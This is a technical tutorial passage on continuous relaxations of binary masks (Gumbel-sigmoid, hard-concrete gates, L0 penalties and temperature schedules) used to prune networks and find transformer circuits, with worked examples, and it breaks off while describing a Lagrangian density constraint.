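# Continuous relaxations of binary masks for selecting neural network components

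## Why replace a yes-or-no choice of components with a continuous one?

A trained neural network usually contains more components than any single task needs. Some researchers remove components to make the network smaller and faster, which is the usual meaning of pruning. Others do it to learn which components produce a particular behaviour. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is switched off. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the components may be attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text), MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention), single neurons or weights, or the edges that carry one component's output into another.

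Researchers record a choice of components by giving each one a number z, called its gate. A gate of 1 keeps the component and a gate of 0 removes it, and the full set of gates is the mask. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied an English-Russian translation model with 48 attention heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They removed 38 of these heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Good small masks therefore exist, but they are hard to find because 48 heads allow 2^48 masks, about 281 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 8,900 years. Edges, the connections between components, are far more numerous than heads. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million in the 13-billion-parameter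 model CodeLlama-13B.

Testing components one at a time is an obvious shortcut, but it doesn't show which ones can be removed together, because a component that is redundant in the full model can become necessary once others are gone. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a larger translation model by removing each one individually. Only 8 removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it, so nearly every head looked dispensable. But when heads were removed cumulatively from across the whole model, least important first, quality held until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply. For example, if heads A and B do the same job, the loss might be 0 when at least one gate is open and 1 when both are closed. Each head then looks useless when tested alone, although the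 model needs one of them.

A search that adjusts all the gates together can account for such dependence. Gradient descent routinely adjusts millions of numbers together, but it needs a loss that changes smoothly with those numbers, which is impossible when each gate is either on or off.

### Gates and ablation values

The usual gated component has the output

z·A(x) + (1 − z)·a

where A(x) is the component's normal output on input x and a is the ablation value, whatever takes its place on removal. With z = 1 the component works as before, with z = 0 its output is a, and with z = 0.5 the rest of the network receives an even blend of the two. No final circuit contains such a blend. It is useful only because it gives the loss a slope: the derivative of the output with respect to z is A(x) − a, so the gradient that reaches the gate depends directly on the choice of a.

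Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues both use zero as the replacement value, which reduces the formula to z·A(x). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare zero with several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched input that differs only in what matters for the task, such as the same sentence about a war but with a different starting year. They also propose optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to learn the constant that does the least damage. Circuit researchers have mostly favoured counterfactual values. For instance, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapted a method that scaled weights towards zero, making it interpolate between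 clean and corrupted activations instead. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the same interpolation to every edge.

The choice of replacement value has large effects. Li and Janson tested this on a task where GPT-2 small, an early language model, must name the right person at the end of a sentence. They measured how much the loss rises when a single head or MLP block is removed. For the median component, the rise under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the rise under zero ablation and 33.0% of the rise under mean ablation. They interpret this to mean that most of the damage from zero and mean ablation comes from feeding the network a misleading value, and little from the loss of information. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, add that zero and mean ablation push a network away from its normal operation, so pruning may pick out a compensating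 solution the model did not originally use. Counterfactual values require someone to design paired prompts, and because the replacement still depends on the input, it can leak information about that input.

### The objective and its missing gradient

Once a researcher has fixed the ablation value, the search for a mask of n gates becomes a minimisation over z ∈ {0,1}ⁿ of

L(z) + λ·Σ zᵢ

Here L is the task loss. Voita and colleagues use the ordinary translation loss, while Bhaskar and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's. The sum counts the open gates, and λ times that count is an L0 penalty. Each open gate adds λ to the total, so at λ = 0.01 a component is worth keeping only if removing it, with the other gates unchanged, would raise the loss by more than 0.01. Some papers use a constraint instead, such as finding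 the smallest circuit whose loss stays within a tolerance, but the choice of components is still discrete.

Gradient descent cannot train a mask if each gate z is set to 1 when a trainable real number ℓ, the mask logit, is above 0, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative of z with respect to ℓ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. For example, raising ℓ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the gate at 1 and changes neither the loss nor the penalty. By the chain rule, every mask logit then receives a gradient of zero, however bad the mask is. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) write the problem in exactly this form in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* and note that it remains intractable.

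Another simple idea is to let each gate take any value from 0 to 1 and add λ times the sum of the values to the loss, which is an L1 penalty. The L1 and L0 penalties are identical for binary masks, as Savarese and colleagues point out, but they differ for continuous gates because the L1 penalty falls with every small reduction in a gate. Suppose a component contributes (1 − z)² to the loss, so that removing it raises the loss by 1. At λ = 0.5, the L0 objective keeps the component with its gate at 1, whereas the L1 objective, (1 − z)² + 0.5z, has its minimum at z = 0.75. At λ = 1.5, the L0 objective removes the component, whereas the L1 objective leaves its gate at 0.25. An L1 penalty can close gates completely if λ is high enough (2 or more in this example), but over a wide range of λ it shrinks gates without selecting which components to keep.

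*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) makes the same contrast for weights: L1 obtains zeros by shrinking values, while L0 does not shrink the weights it keeps. Voita and colleagues preferred L0 because they wanted to disable heads completely rather than reduce their weight. If the weights are trained along with the gates, training can also lower the L1 penalty without removing anything, by halving a gate and doubling the weights that follow it. Li and Janson describe a problem that does not depend on the penalty, which is that optimising the blending coefficients directly is liable to get stuck in local minima strictly between 0 and 1.

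### From one mask to an average over masks

Louizos and colleagues start from a different restatement. Instead of a single mask they consider a probability distribution over masks, in which gate i equals 1 with keep probability pᵢ, independently of the others (a Bernoulli variable, or weighted coin toss). The objective becomes

E[L(z)] + λ·Σ pᵢ

where E denotes the average over masks drawn with those probabilities. This is a smooth function of the keep probabilities, and its best value is the same as before. With all the other probabilities held still, the expression is a straight line in any one pᵢ, and a straight line over the range from 0 to 1 has its lowest point at an end. Some best solution therefore has every keep probability at exactly 0 or 1, which is an ordinary binary mask.

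The pair of interchangeable heads makes this concrete. Their objective at λ = 0.2 is

(1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) + 0.2(p_A + p_B)

The objective is 0.4 if both heads are kept and 1 if neither is, and it averages 0.45 if a fair coin is tossed for each. Its minimum, 0.2, is reached by keeping exactly one head. This value is the same for A and B, so which head survives depends on the starting point and on randomness in training.

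The penalty is now easy to differentiate. Its slope with respect to pᵢ is λ. If pᵢ is the sigmoid of the mask logit ℓᵢ, 1/(1 + e^(−ℓᵢ)), then the slope with respect to ℓᵢ is λ·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which can be computed without running the network.

The loss term is harder to optimize. For the pair, one can average the loss over all four masks. For 48 heads there are 281 trillion masks, each of which needs its own pass through the network, so in practice one samples a few at random. To sample a gate, a program draws a uniform random number u and sets z = 1 if u is below p. This comparison is another step function, so its derivative is also zero. The exact gradient does exist (for each keep probability, it is the average difference in loss between that gate open and that gate closed), but one still needs a way to estimate it with little computation. REINFORCE, an older estimator, uses only the losses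 of the sampled masks and needs no derivative through the gate. Louizos and colleagues decide against it because its estimates have high variance, and reducing that variance requires auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

A relaxation replaces the binary gate with a continuous or sampled one so that gradients can reach the mask logit. Most relaxations have a temperature τ, which sets how gradual the gate is. As τ approaches 0, the gate approaches a step function and its useful gradient disappears.

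### Bias, variance and the discretisation gap

Gradient bias is the difference between the average of an estimated gradient and the true gradient of the stated objective. In the pair with p_B = 0.5, the true gradient of the expected loss with respect to p_A is −0.5. An estimator whose results average −0.3 therefore has a bias of +0.2, which more draws will not remove. Bias depends on which objective is stated, so a soft gate may have an exact gradient for the softened problem and a biased one for the Bernoulli problem.

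Gradient variance is how much the gradient estimate scatters from one random draw to the next. For example, suppose an estimator of the gradient for p_A returns −1 when B is closed and 0 when B is open. With p_B = 0.5, it averages −0.5 and is unbiased, but a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.5, and it takes an average over 100 draws to reduce that to 0.05. The noise in A's gradient comes from B's gate, and in a large model every gate adds such noise to the gradients of the others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the variance in two circuit-search methods, DiscoGP and the Edge Pruning of Bhaskar and colleagues, to the random noise that both add to the gate of every edge.

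The discretisation gap is the change in loss, or in the number of kept components, when a trained relaxed mask becomes a fixed binary one. Suppose three gates end training at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 with a loss of 0.12, and a cut at 0.5 leaves two components with a loss of 0.20. The loss rises by 0.08, and the count goes from 1.9, the sum of the gate values, to 2. Savarese and colleagues criticise sampled gates in particular for this gap, because training uses a new random mask at each step but the final network uses a single fixed mask. Deterministic soft gates also have a gap if their values are still far from both 0 and 1 when training ends.

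### Frozen weights and weights that keep training

How much these errors matter depends on whether anything besides the mask can change. Louizos and colleagues train the weights and the gates together. Voita and colleagues start from a trained translation model and fine-tune the encoder along with its gates, but hold the decoder fixed so that it doesn't take over the functions of pruned heads. The rest of the encoder still can. The ten heads left on the English-Russian task are therefore enough for a retrained encoder, but this doesn't show that those ten were responsible for the original encoder's performance.

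Circuit search is used to study the original model, so Bhaskar and colleagues freeze its weights and train only the masks. Lepori's (2023) toolkit, *NeuroSurgeon*, does the same and offers two of the relaxations, hard-concrete masks and continuous sparsification. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) learn a mask over the fixed weights of the language model BERT and train only a small classifier on top, to reveal what the model already captures.

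Cao and colleagues also tested how much their masks could learn without a pretrained encoder, by resetting BERT's encoder to random weights while keeping its word embeddings. On dependency parsing, the recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure, the masks scored 86.86 on the pretrained model and 54.31 on the reset one, while full fine-tuning scored 89.93 and 79.10. Freezing the weights clearly limits what training can learn, but on part-of-speech tagging the masks still reached 87.53 on the reset encoder, against 93.39 on the pretrained one. Much of that score probably comes from the embeddings, since tagging depends largely on the word itself. Still, choosing a mask is a form of training, so a good score alone does not prove that the model used the selected components in that way.

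A faulty gradient also affects the two settings differently. Weights that are still training can adjust to a gate of 0.7 or to noise in the gates, but a frozen model cannot adjust to the distorted activations it receives. Savarese and colleagues cite a finding that the sampled gates of Louizos and colleagues could not sparsify a residual network, a common kind of image classifier, without its accuracy falling to chance. Bhaskar and colleagues used gates of the same family on a frozen GPT-2 and found circuits that were as faithful to the model as earlier ones, with less than half the edges. The experiments differ in task and architecture as well as in whether the weights were frozen, so results on compression are a poor guide to finding circuits, and vice versa.

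### Four relaxations in outline

Gumbel-based sampling adds random noise to the mask logit and applies a sigmoid to get a value strictly between 0 and 1. Hard-concrete gates stretch the range of this value slightly past 0 and 1, then clip it to that interval, so some gates are exactly 0 or 1. A straight-through mask uses a hard step in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a sigmoid as the smooth function and acknowledges that the resulting gradient is biased. Continuous sparsification (Savarese et al.) uses a plain sigmoid and lowers its temperature during training until it is almost a step.

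| Relaxation | Random or deterministic | Exact zeros in training | Source of gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-based sampling | Random | No, unless a further step rounds the sample | Noise from the draws; bias because the gates are soft |
| Hard-concrete gates with an L0 penalty | Random | Yes | Noise from the draws; bias because some gates still fall between 0 and 1 |
| Sigmoid mask with straight-through gradients | Deterministic, unless combined with sampling | Yes | Bias from the mismatch between the step and the substituted slope |
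| Continuous sparsification | Deterministic | Only through numerical rounding at very low temperature | No sampling noise; the gradient belongs to a softened objective and fades as the gate hardens |

Researchers also combine random sampling with a straight-through step. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which introduced DiscoGP, draws a Gumbel-sigmoid or hard-concrete sample and then makes it binary with a straight-through step. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) trains one Gumbel-sigmoid straight-through mask per attention head, where 1 removes the head instead of keeping it. These gates are exactly 0 or 1 whenever the network runs, but their gradients have both noise from the sampling and bias from the substituted slope.

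## How does Gumbel noise turn a random choice into something trainable?

Drawing a binary gate involves a comparison that blocks the gradient. Gumbel-based sampling rewrites the draw as a step function at zero applied to the mask logit plus noise, then replaces the step function with a sigmoid so the gradient can pass through.

### From many options to one gate

The rewriting relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way to pick at random among any number of options. Suppose option i has a positive weight αᵢ, and a program should pick it with probability αᵢ/Σα. The program draws a separate uniform number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option and converts it to

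gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

which has a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest score, log αᵢ + gᵢ.

The quantity (−log uᵢ)/αᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate αᵢ. The score is minus the logarithm of that waiting time, so the event that happens first has the largest score. Event i happens first with probability αᵢ/Σα. For example, an event with rate 3 happens before an event with rate 1 three times in four.

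*The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) starts from this trick because it separates the randomness from the trainable weights. The noise has the same distribution whatever the weights are, and the weights are added to it. Only the final step of picking the maximum still blocks the gradient.

A gate has two options. Give "keep" the weight e^ℓ and "remove" the weight 1, and the probability of keeping is e^ℓ/(e^ℓ + 1), which is sigmoid(ℓ), the keep probability p. The gate is 1 when ℓ + g₁ is larger than g₂, so only the difference g₁ − g₂ matters. This difference has a logistic distribution, and a program can draw it with one uniform number u as log u − log(1 − u). (The ratio of two waiting times with rate 1 is below t with probability t/(1 + t), and so is u/(1 − u).) The binary draw becomes

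z = 1 if ℓ + log u − log(1 − u) > 0, and z = 0 otherwise.

For example, let ℓ be log 3, or about 1.10, so that p = 0.75. A draw of u = 0.6 adds noise of 0.41, which brings the total to 1.50, so the gate opens. It closes whenever u is below 0.25.

### The relaxed gate

Replacing the step with a sigmoid at temperature τ gives the relaxed gate:

s = sigmoid((ℓ + log u − log(1 − u))/τ)

Two groups posted this relaxation independently in November 2016. Maddison and colleagues call the two-option version "binary concrete", where "concrete" is short for a continuous relaxation of a discrete variable. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) names the version for many options after the softmax function that replaces the maximum. Later papers call its two-option case "Gumbel-sigmoid", which is the same random variable as binary concrete. The two papers handle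 the log-probabilities in a generative model's loss differently, but the mask objective has no such terms.

A relaxed gate exceeds 0.5 with probability sigmoid(ℓ) at every temperature. The proof takes three steps:

1. A sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, and dividing by a positive τ does not change the sign of the input. So s > 0.5 exactly when ℓ + log u − log(1 − u) > 0.
2. This is the same as u/(1 − u) > e^(−ℓ), or u > 1/(1 + e^ℓ).
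3. A uniform number exceeds 1/(1 + e^ℓ) with probability 1 − 1/(1 + e^ℓ), which is sigmoid(ℓ).

Temperature therefore changes how far a sample lies from 0.5, but not which side it falls on. So even when the gates are soft, the penalty λ·Σ sigmoid(ℓᵢ) is λ times the expected number of gates that would round to 1.

The soft gate never reaches 0 or 1, because a sigmoid of any finite number lies strictly between them. A component with a gate of 0.001 still passes on a thousandth of its normal output, and a count of non-zero gates always includes every component. Ng, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Gradient-Based Causal Structure Learning*, had this problem when they used such gates to choose the arrows of a causal graph. The graph must contain no loops, but their measure of loops cannot reach zero while every arrow has a positive gate, so they accept any value below a small tolerance such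 as 10⁻¹⁰ and threshold the gates afterwards. Computer arithmetic can round a low-temperature sample to exactly 0 or 1, but the gradient computed from it is then zero.

### What temperature does to the samples and their gradients

For a fixed u, the relaxed gate is a smooth function of the mask logit, and its derivative is

ds/dℓ = s(1 − s)/τ

For the earlier draw, with p = 0.75 and u = 0.6, the odds of the gate, s/(1 − s), are 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5 at τ = 1. This gives s = 0.818 and a derivative of 0.149. At τ = 0.1 the odds rise to 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million, so the gate is 0.9999997 and the derivative is 0.000003, about 50,000 times smaller.

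For a draw close to the threshold, lowering the temperature increases the derivative instead. With u = 0.26, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the gate from 0.513 to 0.629 and the derivative from 0.25 to 2.3. A low temperature therefore concentrates the gradient in the few draws that nearly changed the decision.

Ng and colleagues give the probability that a sample is at most δ as 1/(1 + (1/δ − 1)^τ·e^ℓ). The first column of results below applies this formula to a gate with ℓ = 0, which is equally likely to round up or down. The other columns follow from the derivative above.

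| Temperature τ | Samples within 0.05 of 0 or 1 | Draws with a derivative below 0.01 | Average derivative | Standard deviation of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2/3 | 25% | 7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 45% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 67% | 0.25 | 0.59 |

As the temperature falls, the average derivative approaches p(1 − p), the slope of the keep probability, which is 0.25 here. The scatter, however, grows roughly as 1/√τ, so training at τ = 0.1 means long runs of almost no signal interrupted by large jumps. Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off: lowering the temperature turns smooth samples into nearly discrete ones but raises the variance of the gradients.

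High temperatures cause a different problem. Maddison and colleagues show that for τ ≤ 1 the distribution of a binary concrete gate has no peak between 0 and 1. When τ > 1, it can have such a peak, and the network can then learn to depend on a particular in-between value. They tested this by training networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. At temperatures where the units tended to take in-between values, the loss of the continuous network diverged from that of its discrete version. For a mask, this divergence would appear as a discretisation gap.

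The noise also discourages in-between values, unless a high temperature smooths it away. A gate with ℓ = 0 would round to closed in half of all draws, so a component that the task needs would be missing, or nearly missing, much of the time. At ℓ = 3 this happens in fewer than 5% of draws, so the loss is lower. Ng and colleagues compared the two kinds of gate on a ten-variable graph. With plain sigmoids, training satisfied the no-loops constraint by shrinking all the gates into a narrow range near zero, which left no obvious cutoff. With Gumbel-sigmoid gates at τ = 0.2, the values ended near 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.5 followed by a pruning step recovered the true graph. This comparison illustrates a single dataset, but they report similar results on others.

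### Why not use REINFORCE?

Rewriting a random draw as a smooth function of a trainable number and independent noise is the reparameterisation trick. Because the distribution of u does not depend on ℓ, the derivative can move inside the average:

d/dℓ E[L(s)] = E[L′(s)·s(1 − s)/τ]

Here L′(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to the gate, which backpropagation already computes. One forward and one backward pass give a gradient estimate for every mask logit.

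For a binary gate with keep probability p, REINFORCE (also called the score-function estimator) estimates the gradient with respect to the logit ℓ as L(z)·(z − p). Suppose p = 0.5 and the loss is 10 with the gate open and 11 with it closed. The true gradient is −0.25. REINFORCE returns 10 × 0.5 = 5 when the gate is open and 11 × (−0.5) = −5.5 when it is closed. These estimates average −0.25, but their standard deviation is 5.25. If the loss falls linearly as the gate opens, the relaxed gate at τ = 1 gives gradients between −0.25 and 0, with an average of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.07. REINFORCE would have to average about 5,000 draws to reach the same standard deviation, but unlike the relaxed gate, it is unbiased.

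Subtracting a baseline from the loss is a standard way to reduce REINFORCE's variance. In this example, subtracting 10.5 makes the gradient estimate exactly −0.25 for both outcomes, so the variance disappears. A baseline cannot remove all the variance when there are thousands of gates, because REINFORCE multiplies each gate's score by the same loss, which also depends on every other gate. Jang and colleagues note that REINFORCE's variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. Reparameterisation uses the slope of the loss with respect to each gate, which removes much of the variance caused by the other gates.

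One drawback of relaxed gates is bias relative to the discrete objective, as Maddison and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that, unlike REINFORCE, they need a network that gives meaningful results at gate values such as 0.4.

The early experiments mostly favour the relaxation. Jang and colleagues trained networks with 200 binary units on images of handwritten digits. The test loss for predicting half an image was 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 72.0 with REINFORCE, and for modelling whole images it was 105.0 and 112.2. MuProp, a REINFORCE variant with a better baseline, reached 58.9 and 109.7. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with VIMCO, which draws several samples and uses the others as a baseline for each one. VIMCO did better on generative models with linear layers, while the relaxation did better on most of those with non-linear layers. For predicting half an image with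 50 samples per input, VIMCO's test loss was 51.8 and the relaxation's was 53.4 on the smaller of two networks. None of these experiments selected components of a trained network, so they support using relaxed gates for masks only indirectly.

### Hard samples

Jang and colleagues also describe a hard-sample variant, which rounds the relaxed gate and trains it with a straight-through gradient. Since s exceeds 0.5 with probability sigmoid(ℓ), the rounded gate is an exact sample of the binary gate. In their experiments, rounding raised the test loss from 58.5 to 59.3 when predicting half an image and from 105.0 to 111.5 when modelling whole images, although both versions used discrete units at test time.

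In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) round their gates despite that drawback, because a continuous mask could rescale a frozen network's weights and so change the function under study.

They also argue that temperature stops mattering once the gates are hard, and set it to 1 throughout. The rounded gate is the same at any τ, and they treat the remaining effect as a factor of 1/τ on the gradient. Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, largely cancels such a factor. But the gradient also depends on τ through s(1 − s). Adam can undo a change of scale that affects all draws equally, but at τ = 0.1 it cannot restore the signal from the two-thirds of draws whose derivative has almost vanished. Setting τ = 1 is sensible for hard gates, since making the unused soft sample more discrete gains nothing, but other values would not necessarily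 work as well.

### Temperature schedules and recent settings

With soft gates, a common approach is to start at a high temperature, where the gradients are steady, and lower it during training. Jang and colleagues used τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)) for their generative models, where t is the training step and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 after about 6,900 or 69,000 steps, respectively. For predicting half an image, they found annealing unnecessary and kept τ = 1. Maddison and colleagues held the temperature fixed in all their experiments and did not find annealing important. They recommend starting the search for a good value near 2/3.

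Mask-learning papers from the past two years use different temperature schedules. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) trains a soft gate for every weight and lowers the temperature exponentially, then removes the weights whose keep probability is below 0.5. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which learns hard-concrete masks for long-context language models, keeps the temperature fixed and gives it as 3/2. That is the reciprocal of the 2/3 that Maddison and colleagues recommend, so 3/2 may be 1/τ. If it is τ, a gate with ℓ = 0 would fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in only about 2% of draws before clipping. The same paper restricts u to between 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁶, which limits the noise to about ±13.8 and avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

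Hard samples are common in searches over attention heads. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, look for the heads that make a model more likely to repeat sentences from its prompt. They attach a Gumbel-sigmoid gate to every head of a frozen model, round each gate to 0 or 1 in the forward pass, and at the end keep the heads whose logit ℓ is positive. Their learning rate of 0.1 is high for ordinary network training, but a mask logit has to move several units for the noise to rarely flip the gate. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step when successive gradients agree, so going from 0 to 3 takes about 30 steps at 0.1 and about 1,000 at 0.003. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* studies a similar effect with the same kind of gate, but keeps a fixed number of top-ranked heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026)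 uses Gumbel noise to sample exactly k candidates and gradually reduces k during training.

The starting value of the mask logit also matters, because only draws that at least partly close a gate provide information about the effect of removal. Csordás and colleagues start at a keep probability of 0.9, so a rounded gate is closed in one draw out of ten. *ConSA* (2026) uses hard-concrete gates to decide which heads keep full attention and which switch to a less compute-intensive sliding window. It starts every logit at 5, so the underlying sample falls below 0.5 only about once in 149 draws. This keeps the model close to its original state early in training, but initially provides little information about the effect of switching a head.

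Temperatures in methods without noise are not comparable with those in sampled gates. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes a plain-sigmoid baseline that lowers τ from 50 to 0.1. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) selects the k highest-scoring heads and lowers τ from 1 to 0.1. In a plain sigmoid(ℓ/τ), doubling both the logit and the temperature leaves the gate unchanged, so τ only sets the scale of ℓ. The noise in a sampled gate has a fixed size, so doubling ℓ makes the decision more certain at any temperature.

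## How do hard-concrete gates make the number of kept components trainable?

Gumbel-based soft gates never reach exactly 0, so training cannot reduce the number of non-zero gates. The hard-concrete gate of Louizos and colleagues stretches and clips the soft gate's random sample so that some draws are exactly 0. The probability of drawing 0 has a simple, differentiable formula, so gradient descent can adjust it.

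### Stretching and clipping

The starting point is the binary concrete sample s, which is the sigmoid of (mask logit + logistic noise)/τ. The gate is

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

where γ is a little below 0 and ζ a little above 1. Louizos and colleagues use γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and τ = 2/3. These values have become the default. For instance, *DPMA* (2026) still uses all three to compress mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of their many sub-networks.

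With these settings, any s below 1/12 gives a gate of 0 and any s above 11/12 gives a gate of 1. If the mask logit is log 3, or about 1.10, a uniform draw of u = 0.05 gives s = 0.059 and s̄ = −0.029, so the gate is 0. A draw of 0.6 gives s = 0.905 and a gate of 0.986, while a draw of 0.7 gives s̄ = 1.039 and a gate of exactly 1. For this logit, the gate is 0 whenever u is below 0.063 and 1 whenever u is above 0.622.

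The gate's distribution therefore has a lump of probability at 0, another at 1, and a continuous stretch between them:

| Mask logit ℓ | Exactly 0 | Strictly between | Exactly 1 | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.968 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| −3 | 0.802 | 0.188 | 0.010 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.168 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.802 | 0.990 |

### The expected L0 penalty

The last column is what the penalty needs, and its formula follows from the definition of the gate. The gate is non-zero when s̄ > 0, which means s > −γ/(ζ − γ). A sigmoid exceeds that value when its input exceeds log(−γ/ζ), which is −log 11, or about −2.40, at the usual settings. The input is (ℓ + noise)/τ, so the condition becomes

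noise > τ·log(−γ/ζ) − ℓ

Logistic noise exceeds a number c with probability sigmoid(−c), and therefore

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(ℓ − τ·log(−γ/ζ))

At the usual settings this is sigmoid(ℓ + 1.60). *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) is a step-by-step tutorial on the method, but its version of the formula omits the minus sign in front of γ and so takes the logarithm of a negative number.

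Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of non-zero gates, and the full objective is

E[L(z)] + λ·Σ sigmoid(ℓᵢ − τ·log(−γ/ζ))

As with binary gates, only the loss term requires random draws, and the slope of the penalty with respect to a mask logit is λ·q(1 − q), where q is now the probability that the gate is non-zero. Louizos and colleagues point out that any continuous noise distribution could replace the concrete distribution if one can compute the probability that the stretched sample falls below 0 or above 1.

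The penalty overstates the size of a mask whose gates are not yet clearly open or closed. A hundred gates with ℓ = 0 count as 83 components, although only about 50 of them exceed 0.5 in a typical draw. This happens because of the shift of 1.60, which is proportional to τ. As τ approaches 0, the shift disappears and the penalty becomes λ·Σ sigmoid(ℓᵢ), which is λ times the expected size of a binary mask.

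### Why not use a simpler estimator?

Louizos and colleagues rejected REINFORCE because of its high variance. They also considered straight-through gradients, which Srinivas and colleagues had already used to train sparse networks, but objected that these are biased because the backward pass ignores the step function.

They objected to the plain concrete gate because it is never exactly zero, so a program has to compute every component at every step. When gates can be exactly zero, the program can skip the closed components, which could make training faster.

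Hard-concrete gates still leave some bias. Louizos and colleagues call their objective only a close surrogate for the one with binary gates, and at ℓ = 0, two-thirds of sampled gate values are strictly between 0 and 1.

### Draws without a loss gradient

Clipping also means that many draws provide no information about the loss. For a fixed u, the derivative of the gate is

dz/dℓ = (ζ − γ)·s(1 − s)/τ when 0 < s̄ < 1, and 0 otherwise.

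At the usual settings, the derivative of the gate with respect to ℓ is between 0.14 and 0.45 for an unclipped draw and zero for a clipped one. A gate with ℓ = −3 is non-zero in about 20% of draws but receives a loss gradient in only about 19%, because the other 1% are clipped at 1. At ℓ = −5, a gate receives a loss gradient in only 3% of draws, or about one step in 32.

The penalty, by contrast, pushes the logit down at every step. For a nearly closed gate, the average loss gradient and the penalty gradient shrink in the same proportion as ℓ falls, so their ratio stays roughly constant and the penalty does not necessarily dominate. But the loss gradient comes in rare bursts, so if a useful component's gate closes early, dozens of steps may pass before any loss gradient pushes its logit back up.

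Louizos and colleagues acknowledge these sparse gradients but do not expect them to cause trouble, since networks with rectified linear units, which output 0 for any negative input, also have sparse gradients and train well. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a rectified linear unit receives a different input for every training example and is usually active for some of them. Louizos and colleagues draw each gate once for a whole batch, so if that draw is clipped, the gate receives no loss gradient from any example in the batch.

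The noise lets a closed gate reopen. Without it, any gate with a logit below −1.60 would be 0, and its loss gradient would stay zero permanently. *L0onie* (2022), which compresses small networks that encode images, describes a related problem with using each gate's median instead of a random draw. Once the median reaches 0, its gradient is zero, so medians are poorly suited to constraining the network's size.

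### One gate for a whole group

Louizos and colleagues describe the method for single weights, but in their experiments they used one gate per neuron, or per feature map in a convolutional layer. All the weights in a group share its gate, so closing the gate removes a whole unit and saves computation on ordinary hardware. In the penalty, they multiply each gate's probability of being non-zero by the number of weights in its group. Voita and colleagues applied the same approach with one gate per attention head.

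This weighting affects which components are kept. One of their test networks recognises handwritten digits and has 784 inputs, followed by hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Closing the gate of an input removes 300 weights, while closing the gate of a neuron in the last hidden layer removes only 10. With the same λ for every layer, training kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with a test error of 1.4%. With a separate λ for each layer, it kept 266, 88 and 33, with an error of 1.8%.

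If all components are the same size, as attention heads in one model usually are, weighting the penalty by size makes no difference. If the search covers both heads and MLP blocks, the penalty must count either components or weights, and this choice can change which components are kept even though it doesn't change what they do.

### Choosing a size instead of a penalty

The penalty makes the number of kept components trainable, but it doesn't let a researcher choose that number. The value of λ that leaves half the gates open depends on the model, the data and the training schedule. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) varied λ for ResNet-18, an image classifier. More than 80% of the gates stayed open across several orders of magnitude of λ, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%. On a simpler network, a systematic search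 for a λ that would leave 49% to 51% of the gates open took at least six complete training runs. *Position* (2025), which advocates constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, repeats this kind of search to show how much work tuning takes.

Their alternative is to set a target density ε, the largest expected share of non-zero gates, and to adjust λ during training. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The training objective is

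E[L(z)] + λ·(density − ε)

Gradient descent lowers this with respect to the weights and mask logits, while λ moves in the opposite direction:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(density − ε))

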